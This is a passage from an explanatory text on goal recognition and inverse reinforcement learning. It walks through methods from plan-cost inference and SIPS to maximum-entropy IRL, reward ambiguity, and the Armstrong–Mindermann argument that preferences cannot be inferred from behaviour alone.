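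The two-goal example used the shortest route of any kind as its comparison, but comparing with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't fit the observations can separate goals that the simpler method can't. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally takes one step up. Goal M is straight above it, L is above and to the left, and R is above and to the right. The step lies on a shortest route to all three, so the excess cost is zero for each and the simpler method can't separate them. But an agent going to L or R could have started sideways without lengthening its route, whereas an agent going to M would have needed two extra steps to avoid starting upwards. Δ is therefore −2 for M and 0 for the others. With β at 1 and equal priors, M gets a probability of 0.47 and L and R get 0.27 each.

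The method still considers only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Ramírez and Geffner describe a goal with four equally costly plans, only one of which fits the observations. The formula gives the observations a probability of one half, although counting the plans would give one quarter. They defend this as reasonable when low-cost plans are much more probable than high-cost ones, and either the two plans being compared differ in cost or each is the only lowest-cost plan of its kind.

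They tested the method in six settings, including a version of the block puzzle with 20 possible words. With a planner that guarantees the cheapest plan, the true word was always among the top-ranked ones. An average of six words tied for first place when the observer saw a tenth of the actions, and 1.13 when it saw all of them. A puzzle took between 20 and 35 minutes on average. A faster planner that accepts the first plan it finds needed about 53 seconds, but put the true word among the top-ranked in only 73% of puzzles even when the observer saw every action. In the other five settings, the faster planner always put the true goal among the top-ranked when the observer saw every action. Later recognisers save more time by checking off landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point.

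The agents in the block puzzle followed optimal plans, so their behaviour matched the method's assumption of efficient action. Ramírez and Geffner generated suboptimal behaviour for two of the other settings, but they did not compare any of the results with human judgements.

### Inferring a goal from a failed attempt

Suppose that someone wants a blue gem behind two locked doors but has only one single-use key. She uses it on the first door, gets closer to the gem, and is stuck at the second. A person watching would have no doubt that she wanted the gem. But no plan consistent with her actions reaches it, so a recogniser that searches for the most efficient such plan finds none and rules out the true goal.

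The Boltzmann-rational model poorly describes someone who makes a mistake because she didn't think far enough ahead. In that model, the agent knows the value of every action and sometimes picks a worse one by chance. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead model such mistakes as errors in planning, using a method called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS).

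The agent in this behaviour model searches for a plan but stops after considering a limited number of situations. That limit is random, so the agent sometimes looks far ahead and sometimes barely at all. During the search it favours situations where the effort of getting there plus a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal is low, though the choice is partly random. When the search stops, the agent carries out the partial plan it has, so it can walk through a first door without having considered the second. It searches again only when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

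SIPS inverts this model as the actions come in:

1. It draws a set of hypotheses from the prior. Each consists of a goal and, as yet, an empty plan.
2. When the agent moves, SIPS checks whether each hypothesis has a planned action for the current situation. If not, it runs the limited search to extend that plan.
3. It raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted what happened and lowers the weight of those that didn't.
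4. If a few hypotheses come to hold most of the weight, it can discard the weak ones and copy the strong ones. It can also alter some, by trying a goal close to the agent's present position or by replanning from the point where a hypothesis and the real path diverged. This can bring back a goal it discarded too early.
5. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by hypotheses with that goal.

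The imagined agents plan only a little at a time, so the observer doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance. In the example with the two doors, three gems were still plausible goals when the agent picked up its first key. SIPS ruled out the red gem when the agent walked past the door to it, and inferred that the goal was the blue one when the agent unlocked the first door.

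Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Boltzmann-rational observers. One of these received the agent's whole path in advance, which no real observer does, so it could focus its planning on the situations the agent would encounter. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and three quarters of the path.

| Setting | Possible goals | SIPS, early | Observer with advance knowledge, early | SIPS, late | Observer with advance knowledge, late |
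|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53% | 42% | 67% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 44% | 74% | 80% |
| Block words | 5 | 78% | 73% | 91% | 96% |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 65% | 94% | 87% | 100% |

SIPS did better than the observer with advance knowledge in three of the four settings early in the path, when a helper most needs to know the goal, but did worse in all of them later on. An observer without advance knowledge is a more realistic comparison. In the gem maze, that observer never did better than chance, because its planning had not converged even after 250,000 updates. It took an average of 154 seconds per step, compared with less than one for SIPS. In the small taxi world, however, it was faster than SIPS and more accurate late in the path, at 92%.

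The researchers also asked eight people to judge the agent's goal on ten paths through the gem maze, six of them inefficient or failed. The correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the observer with advance knowledge. On one path, the agent set off without a key it needed and had to go back for it. When the agent turned back, people and SIPS switched to the right gem, but the Boltzmann-rational observer stayed with the wrong one because its model treats agents as fairly likely to undo their own moves. This was a pilot study with only eight participants, and the paths were chosen to show the kinds of mistakes that SIPS models.

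The accuracy figures also make SIPS look better than it is, because its own behaviour model generated the inefficient paths. Paths made by five human volunteers are a harder test. Three quarters of the way along these paths, SIPS ranked the true goal first for 79% of them in the gem maze and 73% in the block puzzle, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. SIPS always chose from a short list that contained the true goal, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name as a limitation.

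## How does inverse reinforcement learning work?

The methods described so far choose among a few candidate goals, which in the courtyard were the door and the bench. But the walker may also like the shade along the north row, dislike the damp squares beside the wall, and care only a little about the door. To describe these preferences, the observer needs a reward value for every square. Even if each of the thirteen squares she can stand on had a value of either 0 or 1, there would be 8,192 possible reward functions, and real rewards can take any value.

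Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means finding a reward function that explains behaviour. The observer knows the states, the actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and the discount factor γ. He also has either the agent's whole policy π or, more often, demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. If V(π, R) is the total reward that policy π can expect under reward function R, he looks for an R that satisfies

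V(π, R) ≥ V(π′, R) for every other policy π′

or comes close to satisfying it, if the agent is imperfect. This is the efficiency assumption again, but the observer now adjusts the rewards until the agent's behaviour counts as efficient.

### From inequalities to matching features

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In the simplest case, the reward depends only on the state. The agent then collects the same reward for its present state whatever it does, so the best action is the one that leads to the most valuable next states, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives step by step. If we label the agent's chosen action in each state as action 1, the condition for every other action a is:

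(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states after action 1 and after action a, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the agent follows its policy. The inequality therefore means that switching to action a would not take the agent somewhere better from any state. Each action the agent does not choose adds a linear constraint on R, so ordinary optimisation software can find a solution.

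A reward of zero everywhere is also a solution, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore favoured rewards that make the agent's action much better than the next-best one, and penalised large rewards. These criteria are sensible, but the agent's behaviour doesn't show that they are right. IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that other researchers have used different criteria for different applications.

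In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed to match the expert's performance without necessarily recovering the expert's reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for driving might be speed, distance from the car in front and time spent on the verge. If a learner's average for every feature equals the expert's, the two earn the same total reward whatever the weights are.

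One method alternates between two steps. It first finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy the learner has produced so far by the widest margin, then plans the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a small advantage. The first step assumes that the expert acts efficiently, because it looks for a reward under which the expert does better than the alternatives.

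However, many policies can have the same feature averages. A driver who always keeps to the middle of the road and one who swerves equally to both sides have the same average position. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out that feature matching gives no reason to prefer one such policy to another, and that matching an imperfect expert may require a mixture of policies.

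### Rewards that make the behaviour probable

Demonstrations by real people contain mistakes. If a driver misses a turning and doubles back, there may be no reward function, apart from trivial ones, that makes the whole journey optimal. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, handles this by treating the reward function in the same way that inverse planning treats a goal:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

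The likelihood of a reward function is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the observed actions under it, so a reward function can remain plausible even after the person misses a turn. The method produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. Like inverse planning, it needs a lot of computation because the observer has to solve a new planning problem for each reward function.

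Applying the Boltzmann rule separately to each action can also give equally good paths different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B. At the start, the agent can take path 3 or a road that later splits into paths 1 and 2. Both first actions are equally good, so each gets a probability of 50%. Path 3 therefore gets 50%, while paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. On the way back from B to A, the roads fork in different places, so the probabilities change.

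Maximum-entropy IRL instead assigns probabilities to whole paths. Of all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrations' feature averages, it chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits least to any particular path. Where actions have predictable outcomes, this gives

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a path, f(ζ) lists the total of each feature along it, θ lists the reward weights, and θ · f(ζ) is the path's total reward. Dividing by Z(θ), the sum of the exponentials for all paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and a path's probability increases exponentially with its reward.

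The observer then looks for the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The gradient, which shows how to change the weights to improve the fit, is

average features in the demonstrations − average features the model predicts

If the model predicts more of a feature than the agent's paths contain, the observer lowers its weight.

Suppose a woman crosses a park every day by one of three equally long paths, which have zero, one and two puddles. In ten walks she takes the dry path seven times, the one-puddle path twice and the two-puddle path once, so she meets an average of 0.4 puddles per walk. The only feature is the number of puddles, and its weight θ starts at 0, so the model assigns the three paths equal probability and predicts an average of 1 puddle per walk. The gradient is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. With a step size of 1, θ becomes −0.6.

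The paths' exponentials are now 1, exp(−0.6) = 0.55 and exp(−1.2) = 0.30. Dividing each by their sum, 1.85, gives the probabilities in the third row of the table. The model still predicts too many puddles, so the observer lowers θ again and repeats the calculation until the averages match.

| | Dry path | One puddle | Two puddles | Average puddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual walks | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
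| Model, θ = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Model, θ = −0.6 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Model, θ = −1.06 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The final model matches her average but not the exact share of each path, because one weight can't fit both. Its accuracy also depends on whether the observer chose the right features. If a fierce dog is on the wettest path and he has no feature for dogs, the model will represent her avoidance of the dog as a dislike of puddles.

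A real road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues calculated the expected features by working backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start. They applied the method to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The model had 22 features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. It used the same weights for every trip while the destination varied, which kept the drivers' general preferences separate from the goal of each trip.

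The model was given the start and end of 7,403 trips it hadn't seen, and the routes it predicted shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones. Assuming that drivers took the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best version of the action-by-action model gave 77.7%. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route assumption therefore came from learning what the drivers cared about, and only about one percentage point came from assigning probabilities to whole paths.

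### Learning to tell the expert from the learner

Weighted features work when someone knows what to measure. For a robot with a camera, it is easier to let a neural network learn the reward. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, describe this kind of IRL as a game:

min over π, max over R of V(expert, R) − V(π, R)

One side chooses a reward function under which the expert outperforms the learner by as much as possible, and the other chooses a policy that closes that gap. In practice, a classifier called a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The learner then trains by trial and error, with the discriminator's scores as its reward, and the two steps repeat. Abbeel and Ng's method has the same structure, with feature weights in place of the discriminator.

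Ho and Ermon used this approach in 2016 to imitate experts. It doesn't produce a useful reward function, because once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, a perfect discriminator gives everything the same score. In 2018 Fu, Luo and Levine designed adversarial IRL to recover a useful reward function, but it does so only under conditions related to a deeper ambiguity in rewards.

### What efficient behaviour leaves open

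An observer who knows an agent's complete policy, and that it is perfectly efficient, still can't identify the agent's reward function. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any policy, and multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward partially identifiable for this reason. The ambiguity is worse if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

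Potential shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state and change the reward to

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

A reward function can be changed so that the new rewards may look very different from the old ones but the best policy stays the same. In one such change, each state has a value Φ, which the agent gains when it enters the state and loses when it leaves, so these changes cancel out along the way. The expected discounted total from a given starting state then changes by the same amount for every policy, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

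In maximum-entropy models, a reward of zero for every action can't explain purposeful behaviour, because it predicts random actions. But these models have a different trivial solution, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses. The observer can set the reward of each action to log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. If the walker steps north 88% of the time and east 12% of the time, north gets −0.13 and east gets −2.12. These rewards reproduce her behaviour exactly, but the only explanation they provide is that she prefers the actions she takes more often.

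### A reward that fits and then fails

This ambiguity is harmless until something in the environment changes. For example, suppose a lift passenger in a lobby can press a red button to go to a café or a blue one to go to a cellar. She always presses red, and the trip ends after she visits either place.

The reward function R gives 10 for being in the café and 0 for everything else. A second reward function, R′, gives 10 for pressing red in the lobby and 0 for everything else. R′ is a shaped version of R, with γ = 1, Φ = 10 for the café, and Φ = 0 for the lobby, the cellar and the end of the trip. Suppose an electrician then swaps the wires by mistake.

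| Wiring | Button | Destination | Total under R | Total under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Red | Café | 10 | 10 |
| Original | Blue | Cellar | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped | Red | Cellar | 0 | 10 |
| Swapped | Blue | Café | 10 | 0 |

R and R′ rank the passenger's possible actions in the same order under the original wiring. But if the wires are swapped, a robot that has learned R′ will send her to the cellar. R′ is no longer a shaped version of R, because red no longer leads to the state whose Φ was 10.

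Adversarial IRL is designed to prevent this by splitting the discriminator's score into a shaping part and a reward that can depend only on the state. In the lift, such a reward can't assign 10 to pressing the red button, so it has to assign the 10 to being at the café. This works if the agent cares only about states and its actions have predictable outcomes, so it would fail for a passenger who enjoys pressing red buttons.

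Other researchers accept the ambiguity and look for methods that work despite it. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) estimate the whole set of rewards that could explain the demonstrations and leave the choice among them for later. A robot in a new setting has to choose how to act, and in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose that it follow an average of the policies that the possible rewards would lead to. For the rewired lift, that average would be a compromise between the café and the cellar, even though the passenger wants to go to only one of them.

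### Watching the agent in several environments

A better solution is to watch the passenger after the rewiring. If she now presses blue, the observer can reject R′.

For agents that follow a Boltzmann-like rule, earlier proofs show that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to an added constant. The agent's small mistakes help because their frequency shows how much worse each mistaken action is. A walker who follows the rule takes the detour to the door more often when it leaves her with a net reward of 2 than when it leaves her with 1, whereas a perfectly efficient walker would always take it in both cases.

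Demonstrations take people's time, so it matters which environments the learner chooses. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner pick from a fixed set of environments that share a reward function but differ in how actions change the state. Their method first goes through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the one that would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. An environment is informative about part of the reward if changing that part would noticeably change the expert's behaviour there.

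The researchers assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the expert follows the Boltzmann-like rule exactly, and that the learner knows the expert's β. They measure how far a policy based on the learned reward falls short of the expert in the available environment where this shortfall is largest. After the first phase, their bound on the shortfall falls roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. More environments to choose from make the first phase longer but don't slow this rate. An environment outside the set may bring additional error from parts of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal, and more demonstrations in the available environments can't remove it.

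In one experiment, the learner chose from 100 randomly generated mazes with three possible goals. A version of the method without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. When the walls cut off every goal but left the expert room to move, it wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the other squares.

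In another experiment, the learner saw 100 demonstrations in randomly generated environments, and the researchers tested what it had learned in 1,000 new ones. The table shows the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In one set of training environments, all pairs differed by about the same amount, and in the other, some differed much more than others.

| Method | Evenly different training set | Unevenly different training set |
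|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in a single environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert in a single environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward inferred from a single environment did worse in new environments than copying the expert's actions, so inferring a reward is not enough to make behaviour transfer when the learner has seen the expert in only one setting. Active choice helped most when some environments differed much more than others. The version without the first phase did best, although the proofs require that phase. All the environments were small, and the experts were simulated agents that satisfied the assumptions exactly.

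Villin and colleagues also consider experts who don't fit the model, such as a person who is slightly mistaken about the task or more careless than the learner assumes. They show that the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert performs, apart from the usual error from limited data. More demonstrations remove the error from limited data but not the error that comes from the expert, because the learner learns what the expert's behaviour implies. If the only problem is a wrong β, the bound on the extra error grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is 25 times as large when β is off by 50% as when it is off by 10%.

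However, this result requires a single reward function, close to the true one, to explain what the expert does in every environment. Someone who always slightly undervalues the door meets this condition, but someone who plans well in simple mazes and badly in complicated ones does not.

### IRL by classification and regression

Most of these methods require a lot of computation because they solve a planning problem every time they adjust the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* avoids this by starting from the trivial solution, log π(a | s), which is the log-probability of taking action a in state s, and using shaping to turn it into the reward function the analyst wants.

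The analyst first has to say which of the many equivalent rewards that is. He does this with a normalisation, a rule that fixes the average reward in each state. For example, he might require that doing nothing always has a reward of 0. In general, he chooses a reference policy μ and a number g(s) for each state, and requires that the average reward of μ's actions in that state equal g(s). The method then has three steps:

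1. Train a classifier to predict the agent's action in each state, which gives an estimate of log π(a | s).
2. Find the function Q that satisfies Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ × (expected Q in the next state, if μ chooses the action there). The method can do this with a series of ordinary regressions.
3. Calculate the reward as R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (average of Q over μ's actions in s) + g(s).

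Exactly one reward function fits both the behaviour and the normalisation, and these steps find it if the estimates are perfect. With limited data, the error in the reward is at most a multiple of the errors in the classifier and the regressions. This multiple grows when the agent rarely takes the actions that μ relies on, or when γ is close to 1. The guarantee also requires that the agent follow the maximum-entropy model and take every action at least occasionally. Almost perfectly efficient agents are difficult because they hardly ever take inferior actions, so the classifier can't estimate the probabilities of those actions well.

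In simulations, the researchers compared the method with an earlier one that learns from a single reference action. With 200 demonstrations and few examples of that action, the mean squared error in the reward fell from 2.60 to 0.91. With 2,500 demonstrations and many examples, it fell only from 0.70 to 0.60.

The agent's behaviour doesn't determine the normalisation, so the method can produce a precise estimate of the wrong reward. If the analyst of the lift assumes that pressing blue and sitting in the café or the cellar are all worth 0, he rules out R and gets R′. One way to avoid guessing is to use separate data on outcomes. In a simulation with 20 actions, using 5,000 such records reduced the error from 0.443 to 0.210.

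### Copying the behaviour or recovering the reward

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's action in each state and then takes that action. This is the first of the three steps above, and it is enough for some purposes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, if the environment and the discount factor stay the same, the trivial reward log π(a | s) gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the normalised reward does. So if the lift's wiring stays the same, we can work out which of two lift routines would suit the passenger better without knowing whether she likes the café or the button.

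The learner needs to know the expert's reward if the effects of actions may change, or if the aim is to understand what the expert wants. The reward also matters when the learner can't do what the expert does, as when a robot on wheels watches someone step over a low wall.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study this problem, using "misspecification" in their title to mean the learner's limits rather than a wrong model of the expert. A robot may have a different body from the person it learns from, or a self-driving car may be unable to recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to. Such a learner will inevitably make mistakes, and it has to find out through trial and error which ones matter.

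Copying an expert handles mistakes badly because one mistake can take the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow. In a task of H steps, the learner can go wrong at any step and do badly for the rest, so its total error can grow with H². Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that their IRL method can keep the part of the error due to the learner's limits proportional to H. This requires that in every state the expert visits, the learner has an available action nearly as good as the best one, whichever reward function is right. Without any such condition, the number of trials or expert queries a learner needs can grow exponentially with H.

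To save time, their method starts many of the learner's practice runs partway through the expert's demonstrations. This can waste effort if the learner could never reach those points itself. For example, a robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to jump high enough to get there. The researchers therefore also start practice runs from states visited by a less skilled agent with the same limits as the learner, and show that this helps if those states cover the ones the learner's best possible policy would visit.

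## Can a goal be told apart from a mistake?

When the lift passenger switched to the blue button after the rewiring, the observer could conclude that she wanted the café. If she instead presses red as usual and ends up in the cellar, she may not know about the rewiring, she may press red out of habit, or she may want something from the cellar. An observer who assumes that she acts efficiently has to conclude that she wants the cellar or likes the button. If he allows for mistakes, he has to infer from her behaviour alone both what she wants and how good she is at getting it.

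*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that an observer can't tell a goal from a mistake by behaviour alone, however much of it they see, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

### Three explanations of one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is another name for a behaviour model, and it includes all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if the planner turns R into π, written p(R) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and so can predict what the person will do in any state. The observer still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

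Suppose that the passenger does know about the wiring and always presses the button that leads to the café. At least three pairs fit.

| Explanation | Reward for café | Reward for cellar | How she chooses | Original wiring | Swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner with R | 10 | 0 | Highest total | Red | Blue |
| Anti-rational planner with −R | −10 | 0 | Lowest total | Red | Blue |
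| Planner that ignores a reward of zero | 0 | 0 | Fixed rule: red before the rewiring, blue after it | Red | Blue |

In the second row, she hates the café and always picks the worst button. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged for any planner, not only a perfectly rational one. Given any reward function, the opposite planner −p does what p would do with the negative of that function, so giving −p the reward −R produces p(R) again. If p with R predicts that someone will forget appointments and eat too much cake, −p with −R predicts the same behaviour.

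Watching the passenger in several buildings doesn't help. The proofs that two environments can be enough to determine a reward assume that the observer knows how the agent chooses, which he doesn't here. If he counts the wiring and everything else that varies as part of the state, the policy covers every environment, and all three pairs reproduce it. The third pair has a practical weakness because someone has to write her response to each wiring into the planner, so an observer who has seen only the original wiring can't use it to predict what she will do after the swap. But the anti-rational pair predicts new behaviour exactly as well as the rational one.

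Many other pairs of planner and reward function also produce π. Every reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because a planner can output π whatever the reward is. The passenger's trips to the café are therefore compatible with her wanting anything.

A robot acting for her can't protect itself very well against this uncertainty. Suppose either the café is worth 1 to her and the cellar −1, or the other way round. If the robot always takes her to the café and she wants the cellar, she gets −1 when she could have had 1. This shortfall of 2, which researchers call regret, is the largest possible. If the robot tosses a coin, the average regret is 1 whichever place she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever the robot does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

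Economists who study choices over time have a similar problem with beliefs. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person's policy doesn't determine her reward function, discount factor and beliefs about the results of her actions unless the analyst adds restrictions. If he knows the reward, he may be able to infer her beliefs. For example, he can assume that a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Otherwise, he can assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities and infer their rewards.

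### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The anti-rational passenger seems absurd, and one might hope to rule her out with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The principle works well elsewhere. For example, infinitely many rules fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but most people would bet that 10 comes next because the rule that gives it is simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

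They then compare the complexity of the compatible pairs in three steps:

1. Any compatible pair can generate the policy, by running the planner on the reward. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for π with one short added instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A program for π becomes a program for a degenerate pair, one that only repackages the policy, with a few added instructions. One such pair ignores a reward of zero and follows π. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. According to this second pair, the person never makes a mistake.
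3. The degenerate pairs are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair, whatever that is.

What counts as "nearly" depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as one likes. Someone could even design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for a person's true goals and biases, which would make the true pair the simplest. To exclude such tricks, Armstrong and Mindermann consider the operations that turn a compatible pair into a degenerate one or reverse both of its signs. If none of these adds more than c to the length of the shortest program in language L, they call L c-reasonable. In such a language,

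K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where K is the complexity in L. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 200, the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,200 bits.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its reward, because it takes about as long as the policy. It doesn't exclude the other degenerate pairs either, if planners can read the reward function's code. This holds even for pairs that seem slow to run, such as the one whose planner looks for the highest immediate reward and has to run the policy once for every available action. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude these pairs, but one could build others by ignoring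 rewards in half of all situations and rewarding the policy's own actions in the other half.

### Could simplicity be enough after all?

The bound shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that the true pair is more complex than they are. A common simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so if the true pair were 20 bits shorter than a degenerate one, its prior probability would be about a million times as high.

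Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also claim that any pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest pair. They leave this as a conjecture, because "reasonable" has no formal definition, but give three arguments for it. First, a reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number such as the last digits of someone's social security number changes what they will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even with the order in which questions are asked. Third, nobody has found a simple method for deriving goals and biases from behaviour, despite a very long search.

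Critics reply that these arguments show only that the true pair is complex, as we should expect given that human behaviour is complex. The question is whether the true pair is more complex than the shortest program for that behaviour. That program might itself compute the behaviour from the person's real goals and biases, in which case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the true pair because they would have to contain the program. Goals and biases contain more information than the behaviour, but they can still have a shorter description. Similarly, the laws of motion and the planets' positions today are much shorter than a table of where the planets will be, even though they also determine where the planets would be if Jupiter were missing.

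*Preferences and biases, the information argument* supports the conjecture by arguing that biases and preferences together contain more information than a person's full policy, so an observer needs information from elsewhere. A program for the true pair of biases and preferences must be long enough to produce both the policy and a list of how far each decision falls short of the best one. But if the shortest program for the policy already works by way of the person's goals, that list adds little to the length. The two sides disagree about whether it does, and neither has proved its case. The failure to find a simple method is weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has ever had a person's complete policy to try one on.

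The critics' reply is much weaker against the pair with both signs reversed, because a program that looks for the lowest total need not be longer than one that looks for the highest. Even if the shortest program for the passenger's behaviour did contain her real goals, simplicity would give the observer hardly any reason to prefer them to their exact opposites.

One can object that this proves too much, because any theory can be given two changes that cancel out. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of tiny invisible angels that push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist who believed in the angels would make the same predictions, so the choice between the theories makes no practical difference. The choice between goals does make a difference, because a robot that maximises −R instead of R takes the passenger to the cellar. Critics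 point out that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, which a bad theory could get wrong. But (p, R) and (−p, −R) give the same predictions for those circumstances as well.

### Is there a fact about what someone wants?

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* tries to answer a different objection, from a commenter called Veedrac. Veedrac argued that a temperature scale could give hotter things lower numbers, but which of two cups of tea is hotter would still not be a matter of opinion. Likewise, the fact that a person's goals can be written with a minus sign doesn't mean that there is no fact about what she likes. A person who competently seeks a good life is physically different from one who incompetently seeks a miserable one.

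The essay answers that attributing preferences is an interpretation, related to Dennett's intentional stance but with a different purpose. Dennett's observer attributes goals in order to predict behaviour, so any compatible pair will do. An observer who wants to satisfy someone's preferences needs one particular pair, and he can't identify it by predicting behaviour successfully. Veedrac still held that liking something is a real emotional state. If so, an observer who understood minds well enough could find out what people like. But that observer would need to know which mental states count as liking, so this doesn't contradict the claim that behaviour alone is insufficient.

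There may also be no single reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumptions that people approximately maximise expected utility, that a reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. Some values may not be comparable on one scale, and people may form some preferences only when they have to choose. If so, even a perfect method for choosing among planner-reward pairs would give a misleading answer.

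### Adding normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions. *Normative assumptions*, an essay on how regret could supply one, defines these as assumptions that distinguish between planner-reward pairs with the same policy. Observation can't confirm them, so they become part of the definition of what the person wants. In Bayesian terms, they change the prior over pairs.

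In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a rationality parameter β, a path's probability depends on β times its total reward, so reversing the signs of both β and the reward changes nothing. The efficiency assumption excludes the anti-rational reading by taking β to be positive, which is why these methods never conclude that a person who walks across a courtyard to a door hates the door. But it also treats every mistake as random, and many human mistakes are systematic.

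An observer who makes a weaker assumption about how an agent acts can infer less about its goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall disappears over time, he can in general recover only its preferred action in each state, not how it ranks the others. If he assumes Boltzmann rationality, he can bound the error in his estimate of the whole reward function, with the bound depending on how often the agent visits each state.

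An observer could also assume that people's expressions of regret are sincere. In the essay's example, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or a phone. She says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the phone. If the observer assumes she is sincere, he can conclude that she prefers the sword, rather than that she just likes saying these words on these occasions. He still can't rule out an anti-rational person who wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails every time.

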